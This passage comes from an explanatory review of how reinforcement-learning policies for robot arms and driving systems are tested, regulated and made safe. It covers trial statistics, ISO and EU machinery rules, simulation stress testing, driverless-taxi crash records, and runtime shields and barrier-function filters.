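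*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials across eight tasks, including folding boxes and unscrewing. The average failure rate over these tasks is therefore below about 0.3%. The longest series for a single task was 250 trials, which gives an upper limit of 1.2% on that task's failure rate. When the researchers changed the surroundings or the physics without retraining, success fell to about 90%, so failures were at least 30 times as common as the average in the original trials.

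### Eight arms in one cell

Factories often put several robot arms in one cell, a shared work area, where they can collide. In *RoboBallet*, Lai, Go and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that moves up to eight arms between 40 target positions. Each arm has seven joints, so with eight arms the policy outputs 56 joint speeds ten times a second. Any arm can take any target, so there are 8⁴⁰ (about 10³⁶) ways to divide up the targets, not counting the order in which the arms visit them.

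The policy receives a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. The points represent arms, targets and box-shaped obstacles, and the lines carry the relative positions of these objects. The policy uses no cameras. The same small networks process every line of a given kind, so adding arms to the cell does not require more parameters. The reward counts completed targets and subtracts a penalty for each arm that would have collided.

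The simulator prevents collisions by setting an arm's speed to zero whenever its next move would cause one. Plans therefore fail mainly when an arm stands still and leaves targets unfinished. As a safeguard for real cells, Lai and colleagues suggest running the policy in the simulator first and inspecting the plan before any robot moves.

Checking one plan is far easier than verifying the policy, because a proof about the policy would have to cover every layout and every set of targets. Eight arms took about 4.5 seconds, or 45 steps, to complete 20 targets. With 30 obstacles, each step requires checking 28 pairs of arms and 240 arm-obstacle pairs for collisions, which comes to about 12,000 checks for the whole plan.

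The plan still has to be checked at finer time steps than the simulation uses, because a gripper moving at 1 m/s travels 10 centimetres between two simulation steps, and the policy for the real robots was trained with a safety margin of only 1 centimetre. Software then smooths the plan into 1,000 positions a second, so the final check should use the smoothed path. The simulator also counts a target as reached from 2.5 centimetres away, so assembly needs a separate final movement. The graph does not include a person who walks into the cell. Lai and colleagues showed four real arms carrying out such plans, but they do not report the number of real runs.

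### A general-purpose model that learns from its attempts

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model controls two arms, using images from three cameras and the positions of the joints and grippers. The arms receive 50 joint-position commands a second, but one computation takes 100 to 150 milliseconds, so the arms receive five to seven commands during that time.

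The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then from its own attempts. Each step has a reward of −1, success ends the attempt with 0, and failure ends it with a large penalty. A second network predicts how much longer the task will take. Actions that do sufficiently better than this prediction get the label "positive", and the rest get "negative". The model trains on all these actions with their labels. In operation it always receives the label "positive", so it produces the kind of action that worked well.

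For a real factory's task of assembling cardboard boxes, each of two training rounds used 600 attempts without human help and 360 with human corrections. The final policy folded and labelled boxes within a ten-minute limit about 90% of the time. Other tests included handling unfamiliar laundry in a new home and making espresso for 13 hours. In a separate test with T-shirts laid out to provoke a known mistake, training raised the success rate to 97%.

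Current tools cannot prove properties of such a policy. The network that predicts the remaining time is built on a model with 670 million parameters, nearly five times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification contest, and the policy itself is larger. A later method from Physical Intelligence retrains a single difficult stage, such as aligning a screwdriver, with hours or even minutes of data. The company suggests that this retraining could happen while the robot is in use, in which case the count of failure-free trials would restart after each update.

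### Success and safety are different quantities

Most box assembly failures happened because the robot ran out of time, which does not necessarily endanger anyone. A robot can also hit a worker's hand and still complete every box. A trial in which nobody comes near the robot gives no direct evidence about such accidents.

Better task performance can increase the danger. In the study by Luo and colleagues, policies trained by reinforcement learning took an average of 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 seconds for policies trained by imitation. If the arm saved all of that time by moving 1.8 times as fast, it would have 3.2 times as much kinetic energy in a collision.

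*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a working production line that recorded both quality and the presence of people. Two robot arms inserted and soldered cables in electric motors, with a clearance of 0.3 to 0.6 mm. The learned parts of the system were trained to imitate people, not by reinforcement learning, and ordinary programmed movements handled the rest. In 5 hours and 10 minutes, 322 of 324 operations succeeded, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.9%. In both failures, the network classified the cable as in place too early. Workers found the faults in routine quality checks and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

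Instead of a fence, the robot cell used a laser scanner and a neural network to detect people. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed when someone came near and stopped when someone entered the work area. Kim and colleagues call this monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

### Trials compared with machinery failure rates

A safety function is a part of the control system that protects people, for example by stopping the robot when a gate opens. Machinery standards usually express its reliability as the rate of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave people without that protection. One such standard, ISO 13849-1, defines five performance levels, from a to e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

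The table shows the 95% upper confidence limit on the hourly rate of dangerous events for each robot run, assuming that none occurred. The time for the memory card run is 100 insertions of 4.8 seconds each.

| Run | Hours | Upper limit on dangerous events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion (Luo and colleagues) | 0.13 | 22 |
| Motor production (Kim and colleagues) | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Orange juicing in a shopping mall (Lei and colleagues) | 7 | 0.4 |
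| Espresso making (Amin and colleagues) | 13 | 0.2 |
| Run needed to support level d | 3,000,000 | 0.000001 |

Three million hours of continuous operation would take one robot about 340 years, or a thousand robots about four months. A large fleet could collect this much evidence, but only if all the robots ran the same unchanged policy and worked in representative conditions.

The comparison also sets a somewhat too strict standard for the policy, because level d applies to the safety function and an accident normally requires several things to go wrong together. If a policy makes a dangerous movement ten times an hour and a person is within reach 1% of the time, an unprotected robot would hit someone about once every ten hours. If the robot also has a stop function that fails once per million hours, and tests reveal any failure within ten hours, the stop function is unavailable for at most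 one hundred-thousandth of the time. The robot then hits someone at most about once per million hours.

This multiplication works only if the failures are independent and the stop function can prevent every such collision. The failures are not independent if a camera fault makes both the policy and the person detector fail at the same time.

It also requires a reliable safety function, and reliability is hard to demonstrate if the function is a neural network. On the motor line, a worker came to load or remove parts every 12 to 15 minutes, or about 23 times during the run. Even if the monitor detected all of these visits, its true miss rate could still be as high as 12%. Demonstrating level d from such visits alone would take about 13 million visits without a miss.

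### What the robot safety standard requires

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers complete applications and cells, including the risk assessment and how people are protected, according to The Robot Report, a trade news site. The 2025 revision also includes the requirements for robots that share a space with people, which used to be in a separate document. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition.

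ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists two new robot classes and a maximum-force test for Class I among the main changes. According to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, Class I robots have lower force and speed, while Class II includes most industrial robots and has stricter requirements.

Where a robot could touch people, the standard limits both force and pressure. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, explains that force limits usually matter for broad surfaces such as the arm, and pressure limits for sharp edges on tools and workpieces. For example, a force of 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. On an edge of 0.1 square centimetres, the same force produces a hundred times that pressure.

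A learned policy makes these limits harder to check. If an arm repeats a programmed path, an engineer can list the places where it might trap a hand and measure the force at each. An arm whose policy reacts to camera images may take a different path every time, so the engineer has to limit speed and force everywhere the arm can reach. A conventional safety controller can enforce these limits on any command, so the engineer does not have to analyze the network that produced it. Formally proven filters for robot arms follow the same principle.

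The policy still matters to the assessment. IDEC notes that only a complete application, including the workpieces and the task program, can count as collaborative, meaning suitable for working alongside people. The same arm may be acceptable holding a foam block and dangerous holding a knife. If the task program is a neural network, retraining it changes part of the assessed application, so the manufacturer has to consider whether the risk assessment still holds.

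These safety functions also do not check the quality of the work. They can stop an arm before it injures someone, but they would not detect a loose cable inside a finished motor. The evidence for quality still comes from the trial results and quality checks.

### European rules after the 2026 amendment

The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the older Machinery Directive in January 2027. It applies to the whole machine. Software can itself be a safety component, as IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* notes. The regulation requires outside assessment of safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning, and of the corresponding systems built into a machine. It also requires control systems with evolving behavior to keep the machine within its defined task and range of movement.

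Whether an outside assessment is required therefore depends on what the network does. A learned person detector like the one on the motor line could trigger the requirement, but a learned policy that only moves the arm does not if conventional functions protect people. It is less clear whether a network counts as evolving if its weights stay fixed after training.

The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for learned safety components in machinery, but a July 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the list of product laws that determines how the Act applies. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery, so manufacturers should not need a separate assessment under it. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus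 on AI enters into force*, and also changed the Machinery Regulation. Health and safety requirements for AI in machines now fall under machinery law.

Manufacturers can normally show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are standards the EU has recognised for this purpose. In May 2026, before the amendment passed, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers not to wait for new harmonised standards. It wrote that until these appear, manufacturers still have to assess the risks using current technical standards, and should consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

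## Driving systems in simulation and on the road

A simulator can run thousands of cars day and night without injuring anyone, so developers of driving systems can collect far more trials than developers of factory robots. But if the system drives well, almost all of these trials are uneventful.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a simulated car drove on a two-lane highway among traffic modelled on recordings of human drivers. It crashed about once in 6.3 million drives of 400 metres, or once per 2.5 million kilometres. To estimate a crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, a tester has to see about 30 crashes, which takes about 190 million drives, nearly all of them without a crash.

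### Searching for a crash

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to cause a crash. The adversary controls whatever the simulator would otherwise leave to chance, such as sensor errors and other people's movements. *Autonomous Vehicle Design Conformity Validation in Simulation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Eleffendi and Akbas, 2025) describes a 2018 study by Koren and colleagues in which the adversary adjusted the noise in a car's sensors and moved a pedestrian in front of the car.

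The adversary's reward usually favors likely disturbances as well as crashes, because an adversary rewarded only for crashes could learn absurd scenarios, such as a pedestrian running at the speed of a car. Suppose the adversary can cause a crash either by making one of three consecutive sensor readings wrong by three standard deviations and leaving the others perfect, or by making all three wrong by one standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the second sequence is e³ (about 20) times as likely, so it earns a higher reward.

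Eleffendi and Akbas tested an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The controller was itself a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The adversary drove the car in front, choosing one of 36 combinations of starting position and speed, then a new acceleration every tenth of a second for up to a minute. Its reward at each step was

10C + 0.001M − V

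C is 1 if the cars collide, and V is 1 if the adversary drives backward. Without V, the adversary could cause a collision just by reversing into the car behind. The adversary found ways to make the controller fail its requirements.

The remaining term, M, seems to be reversed. It should reward the adversary for making the gap unsafe, but as printed it is 1 when the gap is larger than the safe distance. The effect is small, since M adds at most 0.6 points in a minute and a collision adds 10. Still, testers who use reinforcement learning also have to check their own rewards.

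A crash found by a trained adversary does not show how often the car would crash in traffic. If the adversary finds no crashes, the car may be safe or the adversary may be poorly trained.

### Weighting the crashes

Importance sampling makes rare events common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of a drive x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the modified simulation. Each crash then counts with the weight

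w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of drives.

Suppose a car crashes only when another car cuts in front of it and then brakes hard. In real traffic, another car cuts in on one drive in 1,000, and one in 100 of those cars brakes hard. The tester sets both probabilities to one half.

| Event | Real traffic | Modified simulation | Weight |
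|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| It then brakes hard | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Both, causing a crash | 0.00001 | 0.25 | 0.00004 |

About 250 of 1,000 modified drives end in a crash. The weights of those 250 drives add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00001, the correct crash rate. Estimating this rate to within 30% would take about 3 million ordinary drives, but only about 90 modified ones.

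The estimate is correct on average if every possible crash has some chance of occurring in the modified simulation, but it can still be badly wrong. Suppose low sun also blinds the camera and causes a crash on one drive in 100,000, and the tester did not think to make this more common. These crashes double the true rate to 0.00002. But there is a 99% chance that 1,000 modified drives include none of them, so the estimate usually stays at 0.00001. If one does occur on a drive without a cut-in, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.002, a hundred times the true rate.

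### Traffic trained to be dangerous

Realistic traffic involves too many probabilities to choose by hand. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, the program controlled the eight nearest cars, each with 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, which makes about 1.4 trillion combinations at every step.

Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should do something dangerous, and with what probability, while the rest of the traffic drove normally. The network's reward was higher when the estimated crash rate varied less. Most moments in a drive have nothing to do with a crash, so the training skipped them. In the experiment with eight cars, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

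The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary tests | Guided tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

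In the last two rows, a real car drove around an empty test track and reacted to virtual traffic.

On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the guided tests as in ordinary ones, but the guided tests estimated the crash rate only 2,100 times faster. The crashes had unequal weights, so a few could dominate the estimate, and more tests were needed to average out their effect. Training the traffic in a different way led to an underestimate of the crash rate, much as in the low-sun example.

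The method also depends on what the simulation varies. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the movements of other vehicles and the layout of the road, and left conditions such as weather to future work. They call their estimates unbiased in the sense that they agree on average with their own model of normal traffic. If that model lacks some dangerous behavior, p(x) is wrong and the weights cannot correct it.

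### Limits calculated from sampled runs

Prashant and Easwaran use sampled runs both to bound a policy's failure probability and to choose what to train it on next. Their "probably approximately safe" method compresses each state into a few numbers, then draws two borders around the region that seems safe, one using a strict standard and the other a looser one. The policy's safety is most uncertain between the two borders, so the method trains it further on runs that lead there.

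The method narrowed the range for the failure probability from 21–48% to 10–15% on the pole-balancing task, and from 11–41% to 9–18% on a simulated four-legged robot. The same amount of ordinary training left ranges of 21–43% and 20–45%, respectively. Prashant and Easwaran did not test the method on driving, where a failure rate of 10% would be too high to be useful.

The published formula for these limits also appears too optimistic. For 1,000 runs with no failures, 99.9% confidence and a border described by two parameters, it gives an upper limit of 0.47%, but the theorem it is derived from requires about 0.92%.

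### A policy trained among copies of itself

In self-play, a policy learns by driving among copies of itself. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained such a policy at Apple in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At their estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, that would cost under $8,000.

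One network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. Its observations list points along lanes and road edges, traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of up to 20 nearby road users, but include no camera images. The reward increases for reaching waypoints, making progress and keeping to the lane, and decreases for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, reversing, uncomfortable movements and wasted time. Each simulated road user has its own random weights for these terms, so some drive cautiously and a few drive against the traffic.

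The researchers also had to adapt the simulator to the reward. When future rewards are discounted, running a long red light may earn a policy more than waiting. They therefore limited red lights in training to ten seconds, and report that the policy still waited at longer lights in later tests.

In a long simulated test, the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for US drivers, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. But every other road user in the test was a copy of the same policy, with weights that prioritised safety. The researchers had also reduced the random disturbances and let the policy act more often than in training.

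The policy did much worse in scenes based on recordings of real traffic, with 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers blamed most of them on the benchmark, for example because a scene began with two road users already overlapping. They judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. However, each scene covers less than 100 metres, so the policy drove less than 4,410 kilometres in total and had more than one such collision per 900 kilometres. These scenes may be harder than average driving, but the two results differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

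At very low failure rates, simulator errors also start to matter. Some maps had gaps between lanes, sometimes less than a millimetre wide, and the simulator counted a car over a gap as off the road. The team watched videos of the failures to find such bugs, and eventually counted any point within 15 centimetres of the road as on it. *TerraZero* (2026) criticizes GIGAFLOW for training only on synthetic maps and giving all road users the same kind of dynamics. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that they largely left out perception, and that further transfer methods are needed before anyone can claim such policies work in the physical world.

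### Traffic rules that self-play did not teach

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and were trained far less. On one set of routes in the CARLA driving simulator, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, while GIGAFLOW scored 93.

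Some of the failures came from the reward. It penalized a car for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction. The better policy learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. This explains about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team watched. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training simulator did not. A verifier whose specification only banned crossing the stop line on red would have missed the detour through the oncoming lane.

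The policy also avoided collisions without consistently following right-of-way rules. In 63 test scenes, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road while another approached on a side road, where it should give way. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the team hid the give-way line, the behavior changed in only one scene. At crosswalks, the policy stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians and drove in front of 15% of those already crossing.

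Driving habits learned through self-play work among copies of one policy because every copy shares them. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions". For example, a person on a main road expects a car on a side road to wait. If the policy driving that car has learned to pull out instead, the two may collide, even though neither would crash among drivers like itself. *SPACeR* (2025) proposes using a model of human driving to provide part of the reward.

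Sisask and colleagues also assume that the car observes its surroundings perfectly. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* extends self-play to camera images, but trains the image-based policy with a form of imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

### How many miles without a death

Testing on real roads avoids the simulation gap, but deaths are rare. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

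With this rate as p, the 3/p bound gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

That calculation assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would require enough driving to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that is about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years. They concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before launch.

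In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, one researcher prefers to ask how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have in their car. Suppose they are 90% sure that it has a tenth of the human fatality rate, and otherwise believe it has twice the human rate. By Bayes' theorem, 100 million miles without a death would raise their confidence to 98.6%. The result depends heavily on the initial 90%, which has to come from other evidence.

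### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has the largest published record of driving without a human driver. It lists 271 million such miles through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

That is almost 275 million miles, but it doesn't pass Kalra and Paddock's test, because there were fatal crashes along the way. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a person died. This crash counts because the human rate in the calculation includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

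Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Waymo (2026) compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counts crashes regardless of fault. The next table uses its figures through June 2026, including the number of injury crashes given in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The approximate numbers of crashes are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes.

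| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,030 | 185 | 82% |

The first row is based on only three crashes, so even if the human figure is exact, chance alone makes the data compatible with any reduction from about 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement. In 2023, Feng and colleagues wrote that automated vehicles were substantially less safe than human drivers.

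An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, found a smaller reduction. The study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

A fleet's average crash rate can hide a city where its cars do badly. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. If a fleet drives 8% of its miles in a city where it crashes as often as people do, and crashes 74% less often than people everywhere else, the overall reduction is still 68%.

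According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's research has passed peer review, but analysts note that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's results therefore don't extend to country roads or unmapped cities.

Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car that hits a wall injures nobody, while the same crash might injure a human driver. Removing the driver therefore prevents injuries even if the car drives no better than a person. Airbag deployments are better for comparing driving, since they depend less on whether anyone is inside.

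Phil Koopman argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that safety involves more than net failure rates, because automation can transfer risk to other people. For example, if a fleet reduced total deaths from 100 to 50 but pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30, pedestrians would have good reason to object.

### What the record says about reinforcement learning

A vehicle's crash record depends on its driving policy, but also on its sensors, maps, perception software, braking system and remote staff, and on the company's decisions about where and when to drive. A cautious planner can prevent crashes that a poor policy would cause, and a good policy can crash when it receives wrong observations, as the verified racing cars did when laser reflections were missing.

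Companies disclose little about how much of their driving comes from reinforcement learning. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the company uses self-play to train its automated trucks for rare and dangerous interactions. Researchers at Waymo published a method in 2023 that combines imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning, but Waymo may not use it in its cars. Waymo's 271 million miles are therefore evidence about its service but only weak evidence about reinforcement learning as a way to train driving systems.

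### Software updates and a missed failure

Strictly, a software update resets the count of miles to zero, just as retraining does. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take 16 months, during which the company could not change anything that affects driving.

Discarding all the miles driven before a software update would be excessive for a small change, such as a new sound when the doors open. If engineers can show that an update at most doubles the risk of a fatal crash in every situation, each old mile still counts for half. They need other evidence to show this, such as results from replaying recorded drives with the new software. An update that fixes one fault can also cause another, so repeating only the tests that the old version failed is not enough.

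Years of driving on public roads can leave a fault undiscovered. Waymo had carried the public in Phoenix without drivers since 2020, but in May 2024 one of its empty cars, on its way to a passenger, hit a wooden utility pole in an alley there. The company recalled all 672 of its driverless cars to update their software.

Waymo's recall notice lists three conditions that had to coincide for a car to hit a pole. The pole stood within the roadway with no hard edge mapped between it and the driving surface, the software had given it a low "damage score", and it was in the car's intended path, as can happen when the car pulls over. These conditions tend to occur together in an alley lined with poles, so a tester who never simulated such an alley would badly underestimate the risk. If they were independent and each held on one drive in 1,000, all three would coincide only once in a billion drives.

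### Safety cases and driving rules

Since no single test is enough, developers combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They divide the main claim into smaller ones, such as "the car detects pedestrians at night" and "the car can stop safely if a sensor fails", and support each with evidence such as proofs, simulations, track tests and road records. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover, but a reviewer still has to check whether the claims leave out a hazard.

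The United States has no federal approval test for driving software. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, most of which concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and can order a recall if it finds a defect, so it gets much of its evidence after launch. Some states add their own conditions. California, for example, requires separate permits for testing and commercial service.

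United Nations vehicle regulations, which many countries apply, require approval before sale. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. Authorities combine track and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety work. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a broader draft regulation for automated driving, with a safety case as a central requirement.

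The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also combines documents, audits and physical tests. It accepts simulation if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible, and requires safety reports once the vehicles are in use. Its indicative target is no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. Demonstrating this through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour. Manufacturers applying for approval therefore have to rely largely on the other evidence.

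## Safety layers that check actions during operation

If a safety layer checks every action the policy proposes, engineers may need to verify only the layer and not the policy. The policy can then be any size, and retraining it does not invalidate the proof for the layer.

Suppose a robot arm starts at rest. Before each movement, the safety layer checks that the movement is harmless and that the arm will still be able to stop safely afterwards. If both are true, the arm moves. Otherwise, it carries out the stop verified in the previous check. By induction, the arm always has a verified way to stop, whatever the policy proposes.

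This argument has four premises:

- Engineers can state the hazard precisely.
- The safety layer can measure the parts of the state that the hazard depends on.
- Its model is conservative, so it allows for everything that could really happen.
- A safe fallback is always available.

### A shield computed from a finite model

If a system has few enough states and actions to list, a program can work out in advance which actions to block. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

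1. An engineer writes a model that keeps only what matters for safety. For a car following another, this could be the gap and the relative speed.
2. A program computes the risk of each action in each state. This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the controller takes that action and then acts as safely as possible.
3. The shield allows every action whose risk is no higher than a chosen threshold.
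4. If no action qualifies, the shield allows only those with the lowest risk.

The program computes 18,000 risks, one for each combination of 100 gaps, 60 relative speeds and three actions, regardless of the policy's size. The shield can remove blocked actions from the policy's options or replace a blocked action after the policy has chosen it.

A threshold above zero limits the risk of each decision rather than the risk of the whole run. Suppose the threshold is 5% and an action has a 5% chance of causing a crash but otherwise leaves the car safe. The shield allows this action every time, so a policy that takes it 20 times has a 64% chance of crashing. For a worst-case guarantee, designers can replace chance in the model with an adversary that always picks the most harmful outcome.

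Pranger and Könighofer's software computes the shield automatically, but an engineer usually still has to build the model. Large models are also a problem. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) concludes that shielding needs to scale better, and splits the model into parts that computers can process in parallel.

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues measured what a shield adds to policies that already seem safe. They trained more than 250 policies to move around obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world and selected the best five. None of the five collided in 100 trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. In a further test without a shield, their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%, low enough that 100 trials could show no collisions. They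 had no collisions with a shield, which in this case also handled continuous inputs. The shield replaced 5% to 11% of the actions and multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40.

Corsi and colleagues reduced this overhead by running the shield only where the policy might be unsafe. A sampling method first marks regions of observations that seem safe, and a sound verifier then tries to prove that they are. The shield stays active everywhere except in the regions proven safe.

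### A barrier-function filter

A barrier-function filter works with continuous actions such as acceleration. It uses a function h that is zero or positive in safe states, the opposite sign from the barrier certificates used to verify whole runs. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. This allows h to fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's choice. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) describes filters that find this smallest correction by solving a small optimization problem at each step.

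Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle d metres away at speed v and can brake at up to b = 8 m/s². It needs v²/2b metres to stop, so let

h = d − v²/2b

If the car's acceleration is a (negative when it brakes), h changes at a rate of −v − va/b. The inequality then becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, the car needs 25 metres to stop. The table shows what the filter does at this speed, with α = 1 per second, if the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s².

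| Distance (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Action taken (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 10 | −4 | −4 |
| 25 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

The filter never requires more than full braking, because h includes the stopping distance. If h were just the distance d, the acceleration would not appear in the inequality, so the filter could not choose an action.

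The guarantee depends on b. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s, 25 metres from the obstacle, would hit it at about 12 m/s, although the filter classifies that state as barely safe. Setting b to 5 m/s² for all roads would be more cautious, but the car would then need at least 40 metres of clear road ahead at this speed, even in dry weather.

The inequality also assumes that the filter acts continuously. If it acts only every T seconds, it has to check that the car will still be able to stop after the next interval:

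d − vT − ½aT² ≥ (v + aT)²/2b

With T = 0.1 seconds, the car in the example may accelerate at 2 m/s² only if the obstacle is at least 27.5 metres away.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) used a condition of this form for a simulated adaptive cruise control, with a computer-checked proof that the condition prevents crashes. They compared Q-learning with and without the check, starting from 12,848 states in which a crash was avoidable. The table shows how the policies performed after 100,000 training steps.

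| Outcome | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 10,492 | 0 |
| Fell too far behind | 2,284 | 12,375 |
| Followed steadily | 72 | 473 |

The checked controller never crashed, but it lost the car in front from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer wrote that it fell behind less often than the unchecked one, but their table contradicts this. It did follow the car steadily from more starting states than the unchecked one, though still from fewer than 4% of them.

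The crashes returned when the simulator stopped matching the model. When Fulton and Platzer made the gap suddenly shrink by two units on 5% of steps, the checked controller crashed from three of the starting states. At the highest level of disturbance they tried, it crashed from 41 of them.

### A reachability check with a fail-safe stop

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, applied the induction argument to a six-joint arm on a table where a person is working. The policy chooses target joint positions five times a second. The safety layer runs 250 times a second and goes through these steps:

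1. Plan the next 4 milliseconds of movement towards the target, followed by a braking manoeuvre along the same path.
2. Enclose all the space that each part of the arm could occupy before it stops in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends.
3. Do the same for each part of the person's body, assuming that none of them moves faster than 2 m/s.
4. If no arm capsule overlaps a body capsule, carry out the 4 milliseconds of movement. Otherwise carry out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

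Under the study's braking limits, a joint moving at top speed takes about 0.23 seconds to stop. A hand could move 45 centimetres in that time, so the capsules around the person must extend up to 45 centimetres further on every side. Each check takes about half a millisecond.

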